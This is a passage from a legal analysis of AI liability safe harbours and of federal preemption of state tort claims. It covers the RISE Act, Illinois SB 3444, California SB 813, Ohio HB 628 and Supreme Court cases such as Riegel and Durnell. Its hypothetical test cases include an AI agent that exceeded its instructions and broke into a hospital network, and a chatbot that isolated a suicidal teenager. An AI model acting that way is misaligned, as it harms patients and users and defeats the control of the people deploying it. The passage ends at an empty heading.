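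The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies a defence against suits by the state attorney general, but not against tort claims. The act forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. A company can defend itself if it found the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a company could not use this defence against parents who bring a tort claim in Texas over a chatbot's design.

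Ohio has a closer precedent in data security. Since 2018, a business there has had an affirmative defence to tort claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (S. 2081) in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. It would give AI developers full immunity from civil liability, but only for errors their products make while a "learned professional" is using them to serve a client.

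Learned professionals are people such as doctors and lawyers who have specialised training and a licence, owe their clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when they use tools. The definition of a developer sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. It covers anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand, so a small company that puts its name on someone else's model would count as a developer.

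Under the bill, an error is either an output, action or omission that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. Plaintiffs in negligence usually have to prove that harm was foreseeable, so the immunity covers mistakes for which a developer might otherwise have to pay damages.

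To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current:

- The model card describes the product's training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's competitors describe theirs.
- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden text the model receives before a user's question, any "constitution" that guides its training, and the guidance for people who rate its answers.

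The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. This is more than most developers publish now, since few release their full instructions to raters. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

The developer has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. A developer that misses the deadline loses the immunity only if the delay causes an injury after the deadline. The immunity also does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

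Where the immunity applies, it would override state tort law. The bill would preserve state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside the professional use of the product.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and it appears to have gone no further. Its proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

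### A misdiagnosis under the RISE Act

Suppose an emergency doctor describes a patient's chest pain to an AI assistant. The assistant suggests acid reflux but does not mention a tear in the aorta, which would also fit the symptoms. The doctor sends the patient home, and he dies that night. Under current law, his family could sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for negligence or a defective product.

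Under the RISE Act, the developer would be immune if it had met the Act's documentation requirements and had not been reckless. The family could still sue the doctor, but many states limit malpractice damages. In California, for instance, the 2026 cap on damages against a doctor for non-financial losses in a malpractice death is $650,000. If a jury decided that a competent doctor would also have trusted the assistant, the family might recover nothing from anyone.

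The 30-day rule would matter if the developer had learned on 1 March that the assistant often missed aortic tears. If the patient died on 20 April and the documents still did not mention the problem, the developer would lose its immunity, provided the family could show that the doctor would have seen the update and acted on it. If the patient died on 15 March, the developer would still have time to update the documents and would be immune unless its silence amounted to recklessness.

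The family could also argue that if the doctor merely copied the assistant's answer, she did not exercise independent judgement and so was not acting as a learned professional under the bill. The developer would then have to defend the doctor's diligence to keep its own immunity.

The bill does not affect the claim by the parents of the 16-year-old in the first test case. He was using a general-purpose chatbot by himself, with no professional involved, and the bill expressly preserves claims over that kind of use. The bill could have applied if a licensed therapist had used the chatbot to treat him. It does not apply to the mass poisoning either, because the man in that case was not a professional serving a client.

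How the bill applies to the hospital attack is less certain, because it does not require the injured person to be the professional's client. If the business customer were a law firm using the agent on a client's case, the developer might claim immunity from suits by the hospital's patients. But it would have to persuade a court that breaking into the hospital's network was an "error", which is a strained reading of the word.

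### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers only in disasters. It is separate from the similarly named Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the transparency and audit law that Illinois enacted. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

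Under the bill, a frontier developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had published two documents and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that the model engaged in without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

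The first document was a safety protocol summarising how the developer tests for such harms, what results would concern it and how it would respond. The developer had to follow the protocol until the model's release. The second was a report on the results for the model. Like SB 53, the bill set no minimum level of safety. It also let developers make redactions to protect trade secrets and other proprietary information without justifying them in writing, and it lacked the RISE Act's exception for secrets that concern safety.

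Developers could have met many of these conditions with work they were already doing. A developer with a similar protocol would have counted as compliant if it accepted the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, or if it agreed to let a federal agency evaluate its models. Compliance with a substantially similar framework in another state would also have counted. California's SB 53 is an obvious candidate, so a developer could have gained immunity in Illinois with documents that California already required.

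OpenAI testified for SB 3444. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, linked its support to the industry's heavy spending on AI policy. In a Wired report reproduced by SoylentNews, an OpenAI spokesperson said such bills focus on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted to avoid different rules in every state, and SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

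Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, opposed the bill and gave it little chance of passing. He cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois rejected exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters thought of an exemption with those conditions.

His prediction was right. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), contains no committee vote, and on 22 May the senate returned the bill to the committee that assigns bills. OpenAI had also supported the other act, which Pritzker signed on 6 July, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports.

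### The mass poisoning under SB 3444

The mass poisoning, which killed 60 people, would meet the bill's threshold only if at least 40 survivors had serious injuries. The families could sue the developer for ordinary negligence only if the threshold was not met, so the developer's lawyers would have a reason to argue that more people were seriously injured.

A poison spread through a city's food supply probably counts as a chemical or biological weapon, although the bill did not define those terms. The developer would lose its immunity if its protocol promised not to release a model whose safeguards failed a certain test, and it released this model after the safeguards failed. If the protocol described the test but left the release decision to the company's judgement, the developer would probably keep its immunity. The bill did not make immunity depend on following the protocol after release,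 so poor monitoring of users would affect immunity only if it was reckless.

The families would therefore have to prove recklessness, which generally means the developer knew of a serious risk and consciously disregarded it. Their best evidence would be the internal tests showing weak safeguards. The developer could answer that it had considered the results and honestly judged the remaining risk acceptable. A jury can reject that judgement as unreasonable in an ordinary negligence case, but unreasonableness alone would not establish recklessness.

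SB 3444 would not have affected the other two test cases, because one death is far below its threshold, and so are three injuries and a $40 million loss. Its immunity would have covered harms that might bankrupt a developer, while leaving the developer liable for those it could most easily pay for.

### Certification by private organisations

A developer writes its own safety protocol, so a safe harbour based on disclosure depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Certification adds an outside assessor. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed such a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would license private bodies to set standards and certify frontier developers that volunteered. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when other people misused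 their models, unless the developers had themselves been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball's protection covers only misuse, so it would probably apply to the mass poisoning but not to the hospital attack, in which the agent exceeded its instructions and nobody misused it. In the teenager's case, the two sides would argue over whether a depressed 16-year-old who confides in a chatbot is misusing it.

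California's SB 813 began with much broader protection. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, offered "certain legal protections" to developers that volunteered for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analysed the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of the injury would be an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct.

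The committee's staff called this "near total immunity". The defence would have protected both the developer of a certified product and the companies that deployed it, even if they had noticed a danger and ignored it. In one of the staff's examples, which closely resembles the first test case, a certified companion chatbot encourages users to kill themselves, and a victim's family cannot recover damages for negligence.

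The bill also provided weak oversight of the certifiers. The attorney general had to designate at least one organisation and could not modify that organisation's plan, and applicants would audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This would add little to the plaintiff's burden, since proving negligence already requires such evidence. The presumption would also have had little effect on strict product liability claims, under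 which a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

The bill stalled in 2025. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection offered. The bill may have lost this protection by January 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) omits it from the summary of the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate, which repeats the wording of May 2025, still refers to a rebuttable presumption. TechNet, an industry group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

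Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", and lets developers choose whether to use one. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

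After eighteen months of amendments, the bill roughly matched the ordinary common-law rule, under which a developer can show the jury a favourable audit and a plaintiff can use a critical one. The act also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not "solely" create liability, so a plaintiff can still cite the failure alongside other evidence. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office emphasised the voluntary assessments.

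### Stronger and weaker versions in other states

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would go much further than California. It would create a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for developers and deployers if a licensed organisation had verified the AI product and the injury arose from a risk the verification covered. This limit improves on the original SB 813, under which a certificate protected against claims for any kind of injury.

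But the presumption is very hard to overcome. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly, or misled the verifier, broke its commitments to the verifier, hid newly discovered risks or failed to make required corrections. The plaintiff must also prove, to the same standard, that this misconduct caused the injury. Carelessness is not enough, so the bill would in effect give verified products immunity from ordinary negligence claims.

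If a licensed organisation had verified the chatbot in the first test case for the safety of children at risk of self-harm, the parents could no longer win by showing that a reasonable developer would have alerted someone. They could still win if internal messages showed that the developer had discovered the chatbot's tendency to isolate suicidal users, concealed it from the verifier and thereby caused the death. The presumption would not apply if the organisation had verified the chatbot only for cybersecurity.

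To get around the economic loss rule, the hospital would argue that disabling its records damaged its property. But the Ohio presumption applies to claims for property damage, so that argument would bring the hospital within the presumption if the agent's verification covered cyberattacks.

Ohio's attorney general would normally have to revoke a verifier's licence if a product it had verified caused the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent. Revocation would not help the first victims, because the presumption depends on whether the product was verified when they were injured.

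In March 2026, a committee heard from supporters of the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, including Fathom and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term because the technology is still emerging. The number would presumably rise if AI injuries became common.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) uses nearly the same conditions and the same phrase, "rebuttable presumption against liability", but would have a very different effect because it does not state what a plaintiff must prove to overcome the presumption. Minnesota's default rule of evidence would therefore apply. Under that rule, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some contrary evidence and does not shift the burden of proof.

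Other states have been more cautious. In April 2026 Virginia directed a legislative commission to study verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026). An early version of a Connecticut bill offered companies using AI some protection under the state's data-privacy and unfair-trade laws, according to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A later analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, ending in March 2031. The business group CBIA objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot did not provide "a true legal safe harbor". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would license verification organisations nationally and limit suits against them.

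### Whether disclosure and certification amount to care

The main criticism of safe harbours is that a company can publish an accurate account of a dangerous product and still sell it. The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that a certificate would remove the financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. Deployers might avoid investigating a certified product, since what they learned could later help prove intentional misconduct. The staff also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

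The RISE Act's findings state that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful AI, and that they cannot use it responsibly without knowing its limits. On this view, disclosure prevents injuries because a trained person reads it and decides whether to trust the product. Product liability law already applies part of this reasoning to prescription drugs. In most states, a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. The RISE Act would go considerably further by also protecting a developer whose product could have had a safer design.

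The reply works much less well for SB 3444. Victims of a mass poisoning could not have protected themselves by reading the developer's safety protocol, and no doctor or lawyer would have stood between them and the model. Publication might have helped regulators and researchers press the developer beforehand, but the bill gave them no power to stop a release.

Certification comes closer to a test of care because someone outside the company examines the product. Fathom argued that expert organisations could update their standards faster than a legislature could, and compared them with the bodies behind accounting standards and green-building certificates. Many companies follow those private standards without receiving general immunity from injury suits. AI auditing is also much less mature. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other industry groups called the field "virtually non-existent"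 when opposing a bill on AI auditors, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Their point also weakens the case for letting an audit defeat a tort claim.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that good standards need no safe harbour, because a company can already cite its compliance to show that it took reasonable care. A strong safe harbour therefore matters most when a jury would have found the developer careless despite its certificate. Supporters can reply that juries judge with hindsight, and that developers and their insurers need to know before a release what will count as reasonable care. Policymakers would have to decide whether that certainty justifies leaving some injured people uncompensated.

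## When federal law bars state tort claims

A state legislature can rewrite only its own state's tort law, but the Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets Congress preempt the tort law of every state. A judge must reject a preempted claim however careless the developer was, and the injured person gets nothing unless another remedy is available.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides the doctrine into two branches. In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. In implied preemption, a court infers the override because federal regulation leaves the states no room (field preemption), because nobody could obey both federal and state law (impossibility preemption), or because state law obstructs Congress's goals (obstacle preemption).

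The Supreme Court traditionally presumed that federal law did not displace state law unless Congress clearly intended it to. In 2016 the Court dropped that presumption for express preemption clauses, and it has applied the presumption inconsistently in other cases. Whether federal law bars a tort suit can therefore depend on a single word in a preemption clause.

### Why a "requirement" can include a tort duty

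In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court compared two versions of the same preemption clause. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. A jury awarded her husband $400,000, and the cigarette companies argued that federal labelling laws barred most of the family's claims.

The 1965 version barred any requirement that advertising for properly labelled cigarettes include a "statement relating to smoking and health". The Court held that this stopped legislatures and agencies from dictating warnings but did not affect damages suits, because the common law does not normally order a seller to print particular words.

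In 1969 Congress rewrote the advertising clause to bar states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion. Four justices concluded that these words covered some tort claims, because a tort suit rests on a legal duty and having to pay damages for breaking that duty controls a company's behaviour much as a regulation does. Two more justices would have barred all the family's claims, so a majority accepted that a tort duty can be a "requirement".

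The four justices then examined each claim separately. They held that the clause barred claims that advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims over fraud or express warranties, meaning promises the companies had made about their cigarettes. The companies conceded that the clause did not generally excuse them from using a safer design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) went further. Charles Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, called premarket approval. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing on a device any safety "requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one.

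The Court ruled against Riegel eight to one. Premarket approval imposed federal requirements on the catheter, because the manufacturer could not change its design or label in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. New York's tort duties would have added other requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012), the ruling bars claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, to the extent that they would add to the federal requirements.

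*Riegel* also established that a reference to a state's "requirements" in any statute includes the state's common-law duties unless the statute indicates otherwise. Drafters who want an AI bill to preserve tort suits should therefore avoid that word or add an express exception.

Federal law may bar a negligence claim even though negligence law applies to everyone. In Riegel v. Medtronic, the plaintiffs argued that New York's tort duties covered all products and so were not requirements "with respect to" medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the suit would have applied those duties to a device. A clause that overrides state requirements "with respect to" AI models could bar ordinary negligence claims for the same reason.

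A federal statute with different wording can leave a general state-law duty in force. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine accused a cigarette company of deceiving them about "light" cigarettes. Federal law barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" for cigarette advertising. The Court interpreted that phrase as describing the state's legal rule, whatever the facts of a particular case. Maine's rule was a general ban on deception, so the smokers could sue.

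### Claims that match federal law or fall outside the clause

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) involved the same device statute as *Riegel* but a much weaker federal review. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had let the manufacturer sell the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. This review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court held that the review imposed no specific federal requirement on the pacemaker's design, so Lohr could sue over it.

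The Court also allowed claims based on state duties that parallel federal requirements. If a manufacturer fails to do something federal law already requires, a state that awards damages for that failure adds a remedy but no new obligation.

The Court applied both ideas to pesticides in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Texas peanut farmers alleged that Dow's weedkiller had stunted their crops, although the label recommended it wherever peanuts were grown. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) bars states from imposing "requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

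The Court held that this clause did not cover claims for defective design, careless testing or broken warranties, because those duties do not govern what a label must contain. Losing such a suit might persuade Dow to change its label, but would not require it to. Even a claim about the label could proceed if the state duty was equivalent to FIFRA's ban on false or inadequate labels.

### What *Monsanto v. Durnell* changed

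John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning.

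On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the EPA approves a label only after deciding that it contains every necessary health warning. The manufacturer must use that label until the agency approves or requires a different one. The approved label is therefore a federal requirement, and a tort duty to add a cancer warning is "in addition to or different from" it.

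Durnell relied on the parallel-duty argument from *Bates*, saying that his claim added nothing to federal law because Missouri law and FIFRA both required adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", because it ignored the EPA's decision about this particular warning. He said *Bates* was different because the EPA had not reviewed whether Dow's product worked.

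Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, pointed out in dissent that under FIFRA, registering a pesticide is no defence to a charge of selling it with an inadequate label, so approval could not settle what the law required. The majority had relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not penalise companies for using approved labels. Jackson noted that in 2000 the EPA had fined Monsanto over a Roundup product that could leak onto its users, although the agency had approved the label without a warning about leaks.

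Before the ruling, most courts had rejected Monsanto's argument. The decision could greatly reduce the company's liability in tens of thousands of pending cases, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). It also matters beyond pesticides because several other federal statutes contain similar labelling clauses. Where an agency has approved a specific label, a plaintiff can no longer avoid such a clause by citing a general federal duty to warn.

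The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* describes the ruling as applying at least where the EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk, which leaves room to argue about risks the agency never considered. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects some claims over design, manufacturing, testing, fraud and warranties to continue. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that FIFRA generally lets states regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does, except on labels. Missouri could therefore ban sales of Roundup, even though its juries cannot award damages for the missing cancer warning.

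*Durnell* gives AI developers no defence as long as frontier models face no mandatory federal safety standards. The case would matter if Congress passed a similar clause and had an agency approve each model's safeguards. If developers only had to file safety plans that nobody approved, *Lohr* would be the closer precedent, because the government would not have judged any particular model's safety.

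The vote in *Durnell* also shows that preemption cases are hard to predict from the justices' politics. Gorsuch, a conservative, dissented, while the liberal justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined the majority. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Solicitor General Urges Review of FIFRA Preemption* (2025) had observed that the Court's conservatives disagree about preemption, largely because some of them care more than others about protecting states' powers.

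### Clauses that override a "law or regulation"

Jeanne Sprietsma died after she fell from a motorboat and its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for selling it without a propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act overrode any state "law or regulation" that set a boat safety standard different from the federal one.

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous Court held that this clause did not bar his claim. The phrase "a law or regulation" suggested a specific enactment by a legislature or agency. If "law" had included common-law rules, it would also have included regulations, and Congress would have had no reason to add "or regulation." The act also provided that complying with it did not relieve anyone of liability at common law.

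A few added words can make a federal statute bar common-law claims. The Airline Deregulation Act overrides any state "law, regulation, or other provision having the force and effect of law" related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), an airline expelled a customer from its frequent-flyer programme after he complained repeatedly. The Court held that the common-law duty he relied on, an implied promise to act in good faith, was an "other provision" under the act and that the act barred his claim.

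Lobbyists and drafters know these cases well. In *Federal Preemption of State Law* (2020), Martino, a lawyer for the retail industry, and Kantor, a law-firm partner, advise Congress to use "relating to" to preempt state law broadly and "imposed under State law" to stop common-law damages. They also warn against exceptions for common-law claims. But they say that tort claims tend not to count as requirements "in addition to" federal law, which is wrong after *Riegel* and *Durnell*.

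### Why a savings clause does not always save a claim

A savings clause can exempt a tort claim from express preemption but leave it open to implied preemption. The Supreme Court so held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she argued that the car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal vehicle safety statute overrode state safety standards that were not identical to the federal ones. Its savings clause provided that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

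The Court held, five to four, that the savings clause protected Geier's claim from the express preemption clause but not from the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and had phased these in gradually. It wanted a mix so that it could compare the devices and avoid a public backlash against any one of them. A tort duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

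*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited *Geier*. Thanh Williamson was wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a Mazda minivan when another vehicle hit it. She died, while passengers with lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in her seat, and Mazda argued that a tort suit would take that choice away.

The Court unanimously let her family sue because preserving the manufacturers' choice of belt was not one of the department's important aims. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that requiring shoulder belts in those seats was worth the cost. Most federal safety standards leave companies some options, so they would displace a great deal of tort law if every such option barred lawsuits.

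A savings clause does not have to mention tort to preserve tort claims. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stopped vehicle. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, alleging that it should not have hired a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. Federal law overrides state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers, but preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles".

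In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this wording preserved Montgomery's claim. Both sides agreed that states regulate safety partly through common-law duties, and a duty to choose trucking companies carefully clearly concerns motor vehicles.

Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was closer. He sided with Montgomery partly because federal law imposes no meaningful safety rules on brokers' choice of trucking companies. He doubted that Congress would use such indirect language to leave brokers in a regulatory "black hole". Plaintiffs could make a similar argument if an AI bill used unclear language to override state law and set no federal safety rules. The argument would be much weaker if the bill overrode tort claims in plain words.

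### When state and federal law conflict

A company can claim impossibility if obeying its tort duty would have meant breaking federal law. The leading cases concern medicine warnings, and their outcomes depended on whether the company could have changed its label by itself.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. She argued that the label should have warned doctors not to inject the drug that way. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because of an earlier settlement.

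In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it had to use the label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by six votes to three, because an FDA regulation let the manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth could have succeeded with clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change, but it had none.

The Court also found that state tort claims did not obstruct Congress's purposes. Congress had known about tort suits over medicines for decades and had never passed an express preemption clause for prescription drugs. Congress seemed to regard the suits as a useful addition to the FDA's work, since manufacturers know more about their drugs than the agency does.

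*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) reached the opposite result. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of the stomach drug Reglan. Federal law required generic labels to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not add a warning themselves. They could have asked the FDA to arrange a change to both labels, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law preempts a claim if the company needs the federal government's special permission and assistance to meet its state duty.

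The majority admitted that the distinction would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued under *Wyeth* if their pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name drug. Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court largely rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer can always obey both federal and state law by taking its product off the market.

An AI developer that can strengthen its safeguards without federal permission is in Wyeth's position. A statute that required permission for every change to a deployed model would put the developer closer to the position of the generic manufacturers. Monsanto also argued impossibility, but the majority in *Durnell* did not reach that argument because it decided the case on the express preemption clause.

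Federal law occasionally displaces tort claims by occupying a whole field of regulation. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the family of a worker exposed to asbestos in locomotive brakes could not sue the manufacturers, because Congress had reserved the regulation of locomotive equipment to the federal government. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages against a plutonium plant, even though only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, because Congress had assumed that people injured by radiation could still sue. To rely on *Kurns*, an AI developer would have to show that Congress had reserved all regulation of AI safety to the federal government, and even then courts might allow the tort claims under *Silkwood*.

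### Claims that a company misled a federal agency

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a manufacturer and its consultant had lied to the FDA about bone screws. After the agency refused to clear the screws for use in the spine, the two companies applied again and described them as intended for arm and leg bones. Surgeons then used them in spines. The patients argued that they would not have been injured if the FDA had known the truth.

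The Court held that federal law preempted this claim because the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud. If juries could decide whether a company had told the agency enough, companies might send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents.

Suppose a federal agency had to review frontier models, and the developer in the mass poisoning hid its failed safeguard tests from the agency. Under *Buckman*, the families probably could not sue on the theory that an honest report would have stopped the release. *Buckman* would not bar a claim that the developer was careless to release a model with weak safeguards, because the duty to take care exists whether or not an agency reviews the model. The ruling also does not protect a developer that misleads a state agency.

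*Buckman* makes parallel claims harder to plead. Where an express clause bars any duty that differs from federal law, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant broke a federal rule. But under *Buckman*, the claim cannot exist solely because of that rule. The plaintiff therefore needs a traditional tort duty that matches the federal rule, such as the duty to manufacture a product carefully.

### Executive orders and voluntary programmes

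The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies to write regulations under their existing powers or to challenge state laws in court. The order cannot by itself bar a tort claim, because the president's power to override state law has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows a limit on the president's power to override state law. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty in the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to comply, because neither the relevant treaties nor any statute gave the president authority to require it.

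An executive order can override state law if Congress has delegated the necessary power. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), an order on federal employees' labour relations limited state libel suits over a union's statements. A developer relying on an order would therefore have to identify a statute authorising the president to displace tort claims over AI.

Valid federal regulations can preempt state law, but an agency's opinion that they do so is not enough. In *Wyeth*, the FDA had said in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of a drug label preempted tort claims. The Court gave that statement no weight, partly because the agency had not given the states or the public a chance to comment on it. In *Durnell*, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether agency action counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause, though no other justice joined his opinion.

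*Bates* defined a requirement as "a rule of law that must be obeyed". A voluntary programme in which a federal agency tests a developer's models imposes no such rule, because the developer can refuse the testing without penalty. Even a federal decision not to regulate leaves tort law in place unless the government also meant to keep the states from acting. In *Sprietsma*, the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and declined to require them, and the Court held that this did not bar the suit.

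Congress could pass a safe harbour for developers that took part in a programme, but the bar would then come from the statute.

### A test for any federal bill

A reader can work out what a bill would do to a particular tort claim by asking four questions in order:

1. **What words does the bill preempt?** Find the noun, such as "requirement" or "law or regulation", and the phrases that limit it, such as "with respect to" or "in addition to".
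2. **What does it save?** Look for exceptions that mention common law, tort, liability or a state's authority over safety. A clause that preserves only "generally applicable law" needs care, because a court must decide whether it covers a general tort duty applied to an AI model.
3. **Does the tort duty count as one of the preempted words?** "Requirement" normally includes it, and "law or regulation" may not. If the bill overrides only duties that differ from federal law, compare the tort duty with what federal law specifically demands.
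4. **Does a conflict remain?** Even if the claim survives the first three questions, ask whether the developer could have met its tort duty without breaking federal law or needing federal permission, and whether the suit would defeat an important federal aim.

Suppose Congress barred states from imposing any requirement on the design of frontier models "in addition to or different from" those in a safety plan approved by a federal agency. The patients injured in the hospital attack allege that the developer should have made its agent ask a human before entering an outside network. That duty is a design requirement. If the federal agency had considered human approval and accepted a plan without it, the developer would have a strong argument under *Durnell* that the patients cannot sue.

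If the bill also provided that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, the claim would probably survive the express clause, and the dispute would move to the fourth question. The developer would cite *Geier* if the agency had deliberately allowed several kinds of safeguard to compare them. The patients would cite *Williamson* if the agency had left the choice open only because human approval seemed too expensive to require. They would also have to show that the developer could have added the safeguard without waiting for the agency's permission.

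## What the federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would do to tort claims

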